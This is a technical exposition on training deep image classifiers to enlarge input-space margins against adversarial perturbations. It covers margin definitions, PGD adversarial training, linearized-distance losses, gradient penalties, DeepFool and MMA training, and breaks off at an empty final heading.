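# Training deep networks to maximize input-space classification margins

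## What an input-space margin is and how it relates to robustness

The input-space margin of an example is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes a classifier get it wrong. If a photograph's margin is tiny, a change that no person would notice can make the classifier mislabel it. Since about 2017, researchers have proposed several ways of training deep neural networks to increase these margins, mainly to make the networks resist deliberate tampering. Most of the work concerns images, and much of it uses two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes).

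A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the true class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that it falls on the wrong side of that boundary.

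The size of a change to an input is usually measured with an $\ell_p$ norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows each colour value in an image to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

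With a norm chosen, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin of an input $x$ with true class $y$ as

$$d(x,y) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the classifier gets } x+\delta \text{ wrong.}$$

They count a tie as an error, and they call the minimizing $\delta$ the shortest successful perturbation. If the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, no change is needed and the margin is zero. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, instead give a misclassified input a negative margin, equal in size to its distance from the boundary. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use "margin" only for the smallest distance over a whole training set. Giving each example its own margin, with zero for errors, connects most directly to robust accuracy, as shown in the last part of this section.

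The same word also names a different quantity. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class,

$$f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

The logit margin is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, and it can be computed with one forward pass through the network. But it measures a difference between outputs, which has no fixed relation to distance in input space. Doubling every logit doubles the logit margin but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the decision boundary and all input-space margins also stay the same. A network could therefore increase its logit margins a thousandfold by scaling its logits and be no harder to attack in principle.

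### A linear classifier worked by hand

When the scores are linear, the distance from an input to the decision boundary has an exact formula. Suppose each input has two coordinates and there are two classes, where the first class has score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and the second has a constant score of 5. For an example of the first class, the logit margin is $g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, and the boundary is the line $g(x) = 0$. The point $(2, 1)$ has logit margin $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$.

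In $\ell_2$, the shortest path to the line is perpendicular to it, parallel to the weight vector $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The distance is the logit margin divided by this length, $5/5 = 1$, and the nearest boundary point is $(1.4, 0.2)$. In $\ell_\infty$, both coordinates can move by the same amount $t$. Lowering both reduces the logit margin by $3t + 4t = 7t$, so the distance to the boundary is $t = 5/7$, about 0.71. In $\ell_1$, the shortest path changes only the coordinate with the larger weight, and the distance is $5/4 = 1.25$. The same point has a different margin in each norm, so a margin means little unless its norm is stated. Doubling both scores doubles the logit margin to 10, but it also changes the weight vector to $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, so the $\ell_2$ distance is still 1.

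The three divisors, 5, 7 and 4, are instances of the dual norm. For a vector $a$ it is the largest value of $a^\top v$ over all $v$ of norm at most 1, or in plainer terms the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear score with weights $a$. A perturbation of size $r$ can then change the score by at most $r$ times the dual norm, and some perturbation achieves this, so closing a gap $b$ takes a perturbation of size

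$$\frac{|b|}{\|a\|_*}.$$

Elsayed and colleagues prove this in an appendix. The dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual and $\ell_\infty$ pairs with $\ell_1$. With more than two classes, one computes the quotient for each rival class and keeps the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit, because a lower-scoring class may have a weight difference with a larger dual norm. For nonlinear functions, dividing the logit margin by the dual norm of its gradient at $x$ gives only an estimate of the distance, called the linearized distance.

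Maximizing the smallest of these distances gives the support vector machine, a standard method of the 1990s. Suppose a line $w^\top x + b = 0$ separates two classes of training points $x_k$ with labels $y_k = \pm 1$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by the same positive constant doesn't change the line, so we can choose the scale so that $y_k(w^\top x_k + b) \geq 1$ for every point, with equality for the closest. The closest point is then at $\ell_2$ distance $1/\|w\|_2$ from the line, so maximizing that distance means minimizing $\|w\|_2$ under these constraints, which is the support vector machine's training problem. In the example above, if $(2,1)$ is the closest training point, dividing the weights by 5 gives $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, so the smallest distance is 1.

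The support vector machine maximizes only the smallest margin in the training set, which a single unusual example can determine. Work on adversarial robustness mostly uses the average margin instead. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined robustness as the average distance to the boundary and contrasted this with the support vector machine's use of the minimum. Wu and Yu likewise argue that the average is a better indicator of how a classifier performs under attack. The minimum can rise while the average falls, because a change to the boundary may move it away from the closest example but nearer to most of the others.

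### Why the exact distance is out of reach for deep networks

In the common ReLU design for deep networks, each unit outputs its incoming sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear within any region of input space where the same units stay positive. Finding the nearest misclassified input in that region, measured in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance, is therefore a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is that a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ such regions.

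There is probably no efficient way to compute exact margins for every network. Computing a margin exactly would also settle whether it exceeds a given size, which is a case of verifying that a network's outputs stay within stated bounds over a region of inputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classes this verification problem as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time for all of them unless P equals NP. Approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true $\ell_1$ distance, where $n$ is the number of neurons. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU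 network outputs zero anywhere on the interval from 0 to 1 is NP-complete, even when the network has a single input and layers only four units wide.

These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier, but computing the distance exactly has still been difficult in practice. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed shortest successful perturbations and proved them minimal, but used a network of fewer than 100 hidden neurons to do it. Verification tools have improved much since then, though *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge. Methods that train for large margins, and most of the experiments that test them, therefore use a stand-in for the distance.

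### Adversarial training and the attacks that test it

The most common defense sidesteps the distance altogether. Adversarial training picks a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest perturbation it will consider, and trains the network on the worst input it can find within that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

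$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs instead of clean ones.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point within the budget, the attack repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back within the budget if it falls outside. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, in units of 1/255. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of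 test images perturbed by a 20-step version of the attack.

Danskin's theorem justifies the outer step, training on the attacked inputs, when the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. But ReLU networks are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on the observation that the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training.

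Testing a point with a fixed perturbation budget shows whether its margin is larger than the budget, but not how large the margin is. In the linear example, the worst perturbation of $(2,1)$ with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lowers the logit margin from 5 to 1.5, and the prediction stays the same. With a budget of 0.8, the logit margin drops to $-0.6$ and the prediction changes. The change occurs at about 0.71, the point's $\ell_\infty$ margin. Adversarial training also applies one budget to every example, regardless of its distance from the boundary. Ding and colleagues object that too small a budget leaves the network fragile, that too large a budget reduces accuracy, and that a single value is unlikely to suit all the data.

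Minimum-norm attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary directly. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that takes a gradient step at each iteration and adjusts its perturbation budget as it goes. The budget grows while the current point is still correctly classified and shrinks once it is misclassified, so the search settles near the boundary. The attack returns a perturbation size for each input, so a single run gives the accuracy at every budget.

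AutoAttack, by contrast, tests one perturbation budget at a time. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It needs no tuning for each new defense, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it.

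### Robust accuracy as a count of margins

Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may use any perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$. An ideal attacker succeeds on an input exactly when its margin is no larger than $\epsilon$. For $N$ test inputs with margins $d_1, \dots, d_N$ it follows that

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \epsilon],$$

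where the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build their evaluation method in *Adversarial Frontiers* on this formula. At $\epsilon = 0$ it gives ordinary accuracy, since only misclassified inputs have margin zero. As $\epsilon$ grows, the curve steps down each time it passes some input's margin. The whole curve therefore carries the same information as the margin distribution.

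Now take the area under the curve. A single input contributes an indicator that equals 1 from $\epsilon = 0$ up to $\epsilon = d_i$ and 0 afterwards, and the area under that is $d_i$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i,$$

so the area under the curve of robust accuracy is the mean margin. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) also treats this area as a measure of robustness. If an experiment stops at some largest budget $E$, the area up to $E$ is the mean of the margins after capping each one at $E$, and inputs beyond that distance add nothing further.

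A method that raises the mean margin may not raise robust accuracy at the perturbation budget a benchmark uses. Suppose two models are tested on the same five images, with $\ell_\infty$ margins measured in units of 1/255. Model A's margins are 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and Model B's are 0, 1, 2, 10, 12, so both have a mean margin of 5.

| Budget (1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
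| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

Model A looks far better than model B at a perturbation budget of 4 but worthless by comparison at 8, a common choice for CIFAR-10, even though the models are the same in both rows.

Real networks can also change rank as the perturbation budget changes. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting robustness against the budget for a similar reason, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reported measurements in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. The networks they compared on CIFAR-10 included one from adversarial training and one trained on a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The adversarially trained network had higher robust accuracy at 1/255 (62% against 57%), but lower at 4/255 (32% against 43%) and 8/255 (8% against 27%). They also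 surveyed 22 robustness papers from three recent conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single budget. This practice has continued. RobustBench ranks defenses at a standard budget, and Scionis and colleagues found that moving the $\ell_2$ budget away from that value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defenses by at least five places.

All of these figures come from attacks, which can only bound a margin from above. If an attack finds a misclassified point at distance $r$, the margin is at most $r$. If it finds none, one may still exist, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true value. A certificate is a proof that the prediction cannot change within some radius. It bounds the margin of a correctly classified input from below, so accuracy counted from certificates is a lower bound. Derivations and theorems can establish that a training step enlarges the margin, given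 assumptions such as a smooth loss. Training experiments can show that one method beats another under the attacks used. Measurements of finished networks describe how margins are distributed over a dataset, usually with the lengths of successful attacks standing in for the margins.

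## Approximating the distance to the boundary by linearization

For a linear classifier, dividing the logit margin by the dual norm of the weights gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. A deep network has no single set of weights to divide by, but its logits are roughly linear close to any given input, so the gradient at that input can replace the weights. Some training methods use this approximation to estimate each example's margin and then train to increase the estimate. Others use it to justify a penalty on the gradient.

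### Deriving the linearized distance

Take an input $x$ with true class $y$ and a rival class $j$, and write $g_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$ for the gap between their logits. The boundary between the two classes is where $g_j = 0$. The first-order expansion around $x$ is

$$g_j(x+\delta) \approx g_j(x) + \nabla g_j(x)^\top \delta .$$

For the right-hand side to fall to zero, the perturbation must satisfy $-\nabla g_j(x)^\top \delta = g_j(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

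$$|\nabla g_j(x)^\top \delta| \leq \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

Putting the two together, any $\delta$ that closes the gap has $\|\delta\|_p \geq g_j(x) / \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q$. Some perturbation reaches this minimum, just as for a linear classifier. The quotient

$$D_j(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}$$

is therefore the exact distance to the boundary of the linear approximation, and the smallest $D_j$ over all rivals is the linearized distance. All of the error comes from the first step, where a tangent replaces the network.

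As in the linear case, doubling every logit leaves $D_j$ unchanged, so a network cannot raise it just by scaling its outputs.

### The loss of Elsayed and colleagues

Elsayed and colleagues turned this quotient into a training loss. For one example it is

$$\ell(x,y) = \mathcal{A}_{j \neq y} \; \max\{0,\; \gamma - D_j(x)\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a target distance fixed in advance and $\mathcal{A}$ is either the maximum or the sum over the rival classes. A rival contributes nothing once its estimated boundary lies farther away than $\gamma$. Otherwise it contributes the shortfall. With the maximum, only the rival with the nearest estimated boundary counts; with the sum, every rival closer than $\gamma$ does.

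The numerator keeps its sign, so if class $j$ outscores the true class, $D_j$ is negative and the loss is $\gamma$ plus the estimated distance back to the correct side of the boundary. This departs from the convention that a misclassified input has margin zero, because a zero margin would make the loss a constant $\gamma$ for all such inputs, with no gradient to correct the mistake.

Suppose the true class has logit 5 and two rivals have logits 3 and 2, and the norms of the gradient differences are 4 and 10. The estimated distances are $2/4 = 0.5$ and $3/10 = 0.3$, so the nearer boundary belongs to the class with the lowest logit. With $\gamma = 0.6$ the two terms are 0.1 and 0.3, so the loss is 0.3 with the maximum and 0.4 with the sum. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) reimplements the loss but measures the distance only to the highest-scoring rival, which greatly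 reduces the computation. In this example, that shortcut would leave out the nearer boundary and give a loss of 0.1.

To make the loss work in practice, Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which is close to zero where the logit gap is flat. They also clip the loss to limit the influence of any single badly misclassified example, and add the usual cross-entropy loss.

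They apply the same loss at hidden layers as well. If $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, with $h_0 = x$, the estimate becomes

$$D_j^{(l)}(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\varepsilon + \|\nabla_{h_l} f_y(x) - \nabla_{h_l} f_j(x)\|_q} .$$

Only the term for $l = 0$ estimates an input-space margin. A hidden-layer distance depends on the scale of that layer's outputs. Multiplying a layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but makes every distance in that layer ten times as large.

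### What the frozen denominator leaves out

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss. Writing $g$ for the logit gap and $G = \|\nabla_x g\|_q$ for the denominator, the gradient of the estimated distance is

$$\nabla_\theta D = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta g \;-\; \frac{g}{G^2}\,\nabla_\theta G .$$

The first term raises the logit gap at $x$. The second lowers the input gradient, flattening the function around $x$ so that an attacker's perturbation of a given size changes the gap less. Because $G$ contains a derivative with respect to the input, $\nabla_\theta G$ requires second derivatives. Brooks and colleagues explain that Elsayed and colleagues considered these too computationally demanding. Elsayed and colleagues instead recompute $G$ at each step but treat it as a constant during backpropagation, which removes the second term.

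The remaining update, $\nabla_\theta g / G$, moves the weights in the same direction as a hinge loss on the plain logit margin at the clean input, scaled by $1/G$. The denominator still affects which examples fall short of $\gamma$, and it gives more weight to those with small gradients. However, the update has no term that directly reduces the network's gradients, which may shrink or grow as a side effect.

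Freezing the denominator makes training scale up the logits, although the quotient was meant to make such scaling useless. Suppose the network's last operation multiplies all logits by an adjustable number $c$. The estimate $D$ does not depend on $c$. In the full gradient with respect to $c$, the numerator and denominator contribute $D/c$ and $-D/c$, which cancel. With the denominator frozen, only $D/c$ remains, so training increases $c$ for each correctly classified example closer than $\gamma$, even though this changes neither the boundary nor $D$.

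In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) tested the missing term on a small fully connected network for MNIST. Without any margin term, the network misclassified 1.79% of test images. Adding their margin term lowered this to 1.46% with the derivatives through the input gradient blocked, and to 0.90% with them included. The comparison covers ordinary accuracy on one easy dataset, so it supports including these derivatives but doesn't show how much doing so would enlarge the margins. Networks that Elsayed and colleagues trained with the derivatives blocked still withstood the attacks they tried better than conventionally trained networks did.

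### Penalizing the gradient as a separate term

Another approach lets the ordinary loss raise the logit gap and adds a penalty that lowers the gradient. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) derives such a penalty from a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ margin of a correctly classified example. The bound uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the input, and its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is proportional to the gap between the true class's output and the largest output among the other classes, divided by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere within the margin's radius of the example.

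That maximum is out of reach, because the radius is the unknown margin. They penalized the Jacobian at the $m$ training points only:

$$R_F = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \|J(x_i)\|_F^2 ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, and it avoids a costly matrix decomposition at every step. Even so, Sokolić and colleagues found the gradient of this penalty expensive, and they proposed a cheaper version that works one layer at a time and uses a single randomly chosen class per example. Their main goal was accuracy on unseen data, and resistance to attack came second. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) later presented an efficient algorithm for penalizing the full input-output Jacobian, with the stated purpose of increasing classification margins.

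Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, penalized differences between class gradients instead. Their term is an average over the $m$ training points and over all pairs of the $K$ classes:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{mK^2} \sum_{i} \sum_{j,k} \big\|\nabla (f_j - f_k)(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

$\Omega$ suits the problem better than $R_F$, which penalizes the whole Jacobian. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the predictions, $\Omega$ and the cross-entropy loss unchanged, but it changes $R_F$. $R_F$ can therefore penalize gradients that don't affect the boundary.

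Both penalties act directly on the part of the quotient that Elsayed and colleagues freeze. But they have the opposite scaling problem, because halving all the logits cuts either penalty to a quarter without changing any margin. Cross-entropy counteracts this, since for a correctly classified example it usually rises as the logits shrink, and the balance depends on the penalty's weight. Differentiating the whole quotient avoids the problem, because rescaling the logits then doesn't change the objective.

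Matyasko and Chau proposed maximizing the geometric margin of a deep network in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning* (2017), a year before Elsayed and colleagues. Their objective extends that of the support vector machine, and they show that it is equivalent to a robust optimization problem, in which the network trains against worst-case perturbations. In adversarial training, the attack finds a perturbation and the weight update then treats it as fixed. Matyasko and Chau say in the notes to their code that their method retains information about how the perturbation depends on the model's parameters. Treating the denominator as a constant discards the same kind of information.

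### How wrong the estimate can be

Linearization can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary. For example, let the logit gap be $g(x) = 2 - x^2$, so that the classifier is correct between $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, and take the input $x = 0.1$. The nearest boundary point is $\sqrt{2}$, at a distance of about 1.31. The gap at the input is 1.99 and the gradient has magnitude 0.2, so the linearized distance is $1.99/0.2 = 9.95$, more than seven times the true distance.

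The score $4 - x^4$ factors as $(2 - x^2)(2 + x^2)$. The second factor is always positive, so this score has the same sign as $2 - x^2$ everywhere, and the two classifiers make identical predictions and have identical margins. But at $x = 0.1$ the new gap is 3.9999 and the gradient has size 0.004, so the linearized distance is about 1,000. If training changed the first score into the second, this margin would appear to grow a hundredfold even though the boundary had not moved.

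| Input $x$ | True distance | Linearized, $2 - x^2$ | Linearized, $4 - x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.314 | 9.95 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 1.75 | 7.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.414 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.130 |

The estimates improve as the input approaches the boundary. At 1.3 they are 4% and 14% too large. The worst errors occur where the score is nearly flat, which can happen far from the boundary or fairly close to it.

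The hinge loss gives no gradient for an example whose estimated distance exceeds the target $\gamma$, even if the estimate is too high. With $\gamma = 2$, the example at $x = 0.1$ has an estimated distance of 9.95 and therefore zero loss, although its real margin is 1.31, below the target. The small constant $\varepsilon$ does not fix this. At $x = 0$ the gradient of the network vanishes and the estimate becomes $2/\varepsilon$, which is finite but unrelated to the real distance.

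The linearized distance can also be too small. Suppose the logit gap is $e^{-x} - e^{-3}$, which reaches zero at $x = 3$. From $x = 0$ the true distance is 3, but the linearized distance is only 0.95 because the gap falls steeply at first and then levels off. If the gap is a convex function around the input, it lies above its tangent, so the linearized distance is an underestimate. If the gap is concave, like $2 - x^2$, it lies below its tangent, so the linearized distance is an overestimate. A deep network's logit gaps are usually neither convex nor concave, so the linearized distance alone gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the margin.

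### Linearizing repeatedly

An obvious remedy is to move to the estimated boundary point, linearize again there and continue. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an attack this way. At each step it computes the linearized distance to every rival class from the current point, picks the nearest and moves there. In $\ell_2$, with $g$ the gap to that rival, the step is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2} \, \nabla g(x_i) .$$

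The attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary, the attack lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. For two classes, the iteration is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero.

For $e^{-x} - e^{-3}$, starting from 0, the first step reaches 0.95, the third 2.51 and the fifth 2.995, so repeating the linearization removes nearly all of the error. For $2 - x^2$, starting from 0.1, the first step lands at 10.05, where the prediction has already changed, so DeepFool stops and returns 9.95 without reducing the error. Five more Newton steps would have brought the total displacement back to 1.3145, almost the true distance. DeepFool can therefore correct a first estimate that is too short, but its stopping rule prevents it from correcting one that is too long. When DeepFool succeeds, the length it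 returns is an upper bound on the margin, whereas a single linearized distance may be smaller than the margin.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and need not find the shortest perturbation. In their tests on a small convolutional network for MNIST, its average perturbation was 0.20 of the image's $\ell_2$ length, compared with 0.25 for an optimization-based attack. DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, while the other attack took more than 4. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed size in every coordinate, needed perturbations about five times as large as DeepFool's. That comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because it used $\ell_2$ and the one-step method is designed for $\ell_\infty$. DeepFool found smaller perturbations than the other attacks, but how close they were to the true minimum remained unknown.

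Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, put DeepFool inside the training objective. For each training example $k$ they run the attack, obtain a perturbation $\Delta_k$ and compute its relative size $\rho_k = \|\Delta_k\|_p / \|x_k\|_p$. They then add to the ordinary loss

$$\lambda \sum_{k \text{ correct}} \exp(-c\,\rho_k) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{k \text{ wrong}} \exp(d\,\rho_k),$$

with positive constants $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$. The first sum falls as correctly classified examples move away from the boundary. For misclassified examples, the attack aims at the true class, and the second sum falls as the distance to the correct side shrinks. Every step of DeepFool is a formula in the network's outputs and gradients, so Yan and colleagues differentiate through the entire sequence, second derivatives included. The update therefore acts on the logit gap and the input gradient together, at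 each point the attack passes through.

The exponential keeps examples that are already far from the boundary from dominating the sum. Yan and colleagues (2019) analysed the objective without it, using the plain sum of signed distances, for a linear classifier with equally many examples in two classes. The best weight vector then points from the mean of one class to the mean of the other, and every example has equal influence regardless of its distance from the boundary. They tried this on two tall, thin rectangles of points, one near $x_1 = -1$ with heights from $-4$ to 2, the other near $x_1 = 1$ with heights from $-2$ to 4. The class means are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, so maximizing the sum of distances gives a diagonal boundary. A diagonal through the midpoint misclassifies about a sixth of each class, even though a vertical line separates the classes with a margin of about 1.

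Their 2019 method goes further and ignores most examples in each batch. A correctly classified example enters the margin term only if its perturbation is the shortest for its class in the batch and among the shortest 20% overall. In the experiment with rectangles, this recovered the separating line with the largest margin. The threshold $\gamma$ in Elsayed and colleagues' loss serves a similar purpose, since examples beyond it contribute nothing.

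*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) describes the loss of Elsayed and colleagues as a simplified and efficient version of repeated linearization. The accuracy lost through this simplification depends on how often one step is enough. Yan and colleagues (2019) report that DeepFool takes one to three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three to six on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When DeepFool needs a second step, the first linear estimate has fallen short of the boundary. The step counts are therefore a rough indication of underestimates, which occur mostly on ImageNet. They can't be used to detect overestimates, because an attack that overshoots the boundary also finishes in one step.

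### When the estimate can be trusted

The linearized distance $D = g(x)/G$ uses the gradient at a single point, so any guarantee has to limit how much the gradient changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose that everywhere within a radius $R$ of $x$ the gradient of $g$ differs from its value at $x$ by at most $\tau$, measured in the dual norm. The tangent's error at distance $r$ is then at most $\tau r$, and the true distance $d$ to this rival's boundary satisfies

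$$\frac{g(x)}{G + \tau} \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{g(x)}{G - \tau},$$

provided that $\tau < G$ and that the upper value is no larger than $R$. If the gradient varies by at most 10% of its size, the true distance lies between 0.91 and 1.11 times the estimate. With several rivals, the bounds apply to each in turn.

For smooth scores, a limit on curvature does the same job. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and let $\kappa = LD/G$, the largest fraction by which it can change over the estimated distance. The tangent's error at distance $r$ is now at most $Lr^2/2$, and solving the resulting quadratic equations gives, for $0 < \kappa \leq 1/2$,

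$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2\kappa} - 1}{\kappa}\, D \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2\kappa}}{\kappa}\, D .$$

At $\kappa = 0.1$, the true distance is within 6% of the estimate. For $2 - x^2$, where $L = 2$, $\kappa$ is 0.09 at $x = 1.3$, which is consistent with the 4% error in the table. At $x = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 99.5 and no upper bound of this kind exists. The lower bound still holds there and gives 1.31, which is exact because the curvature of this score is constant and always lowers the score.

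ReLU networks have no finite $L$, since their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off, but the bound with $\tau$ still applies. If the ball of radius $D$ around $x$ lies inside one linear region, $\tau$ is zero and the estimate is exact. If the ball extends into other regions, the gradient at $x$ gives no information about how large $\tau$ might be.

Hein and Andriushchenko's main theorem turns this into a guarantee for smooth classifiers. They replace the gradient at $x$ with the largest one in a ball around it. For any radius $R$, the prediction cannot change within the distance

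$$\min\left\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{\|z - x\|_p \leq R} \|\nabla f_c(z) - \nabla f_j(z)\|_q}, \; R \right\},$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, and one can choose the $R$ that makes this largest. At $x = 0.1$ the theorem gives a certified radius of about 0.95 for the score $2 - x^2$ and 0.93 for $4 - x^4$. Both are below the true 1.31, as they must be, and they barely differ, whereas the linearized distances differ by a factor of 100.

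The maximum in the denominator is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a bound on it for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A single bound on the gradient over the whole input space takes less computation because it is computed only once. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average guarantee from this global bound was between 13% and 69% of the one from the local bound, depending on the dataset and training method. They concluded that global bounds would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. Their training penalty, like that of Sokolić and colleagues, covers the gradient only at the training points, so it doesn't directly limit how the gradient varies between them.

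## Increasing the true margin with a separate perturbation budget for each example

The linearized distance uses the gradient at the clean input, where the score may behave quite differently than at the boundary. A training method can instead search for the nearest misclassified point and push the boundary away from the input there. The distance to this point becomes the example's perturbation budget, and training remeasures it as the network changes. Ding and colleagues built max-margin adversarial (MMA) training on this idea. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) derives a more general formula for the gradient of the margin and uses it in a second method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART).

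### The objective of MMA training

MMA training starts from the objective

$$\min_\theta \left\{ \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} \; + \; \beta \sum_{j \text{ wrong}} J_\theta(x_j, y_j) \right\},$$

where $d_\theta$ is the true margin, $J_\theta$ is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two sums. As with $\gamma$ in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, an example whose margin exceeds the threshold $d_{\max}$ contributes nothing. Below the threshold, each unit of margin gained counts the same, whether the example is close to the boundary or far from it. For a fixed set of correctly classified examples, minimizing the first sum therefore maximizes the average of their margins, each capped at $d_{\max}$. That average is also the area under their robust accuracy curve up to $d_{\max}$.

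The second sum handles misclassified examples, whose zero margins give training no gradient to follow.

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues tried thresholds of 12, 20 and 32 in units of 1/255, all larger than the usual fixed budget of 8. A high threshold is less risky than a high fixed budget because an example's perturbation grows only if its margin does. With a threshold of 32, an example with a margin of 2 is perturbed by about 2, whereas a fixed budget of 32 would perturb it by 32.

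Computing the gradient of $d_\theta$ is the hard part, because the margin is a minimum over the perturbations that succeed, and the weights determine which ones do. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the set of perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ is the same for every network. Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for the weight update in adversarial training, requires a fixed set, so it doesn't apply directly to the margin.

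### Why a step at the nearest boundary point increases the margin

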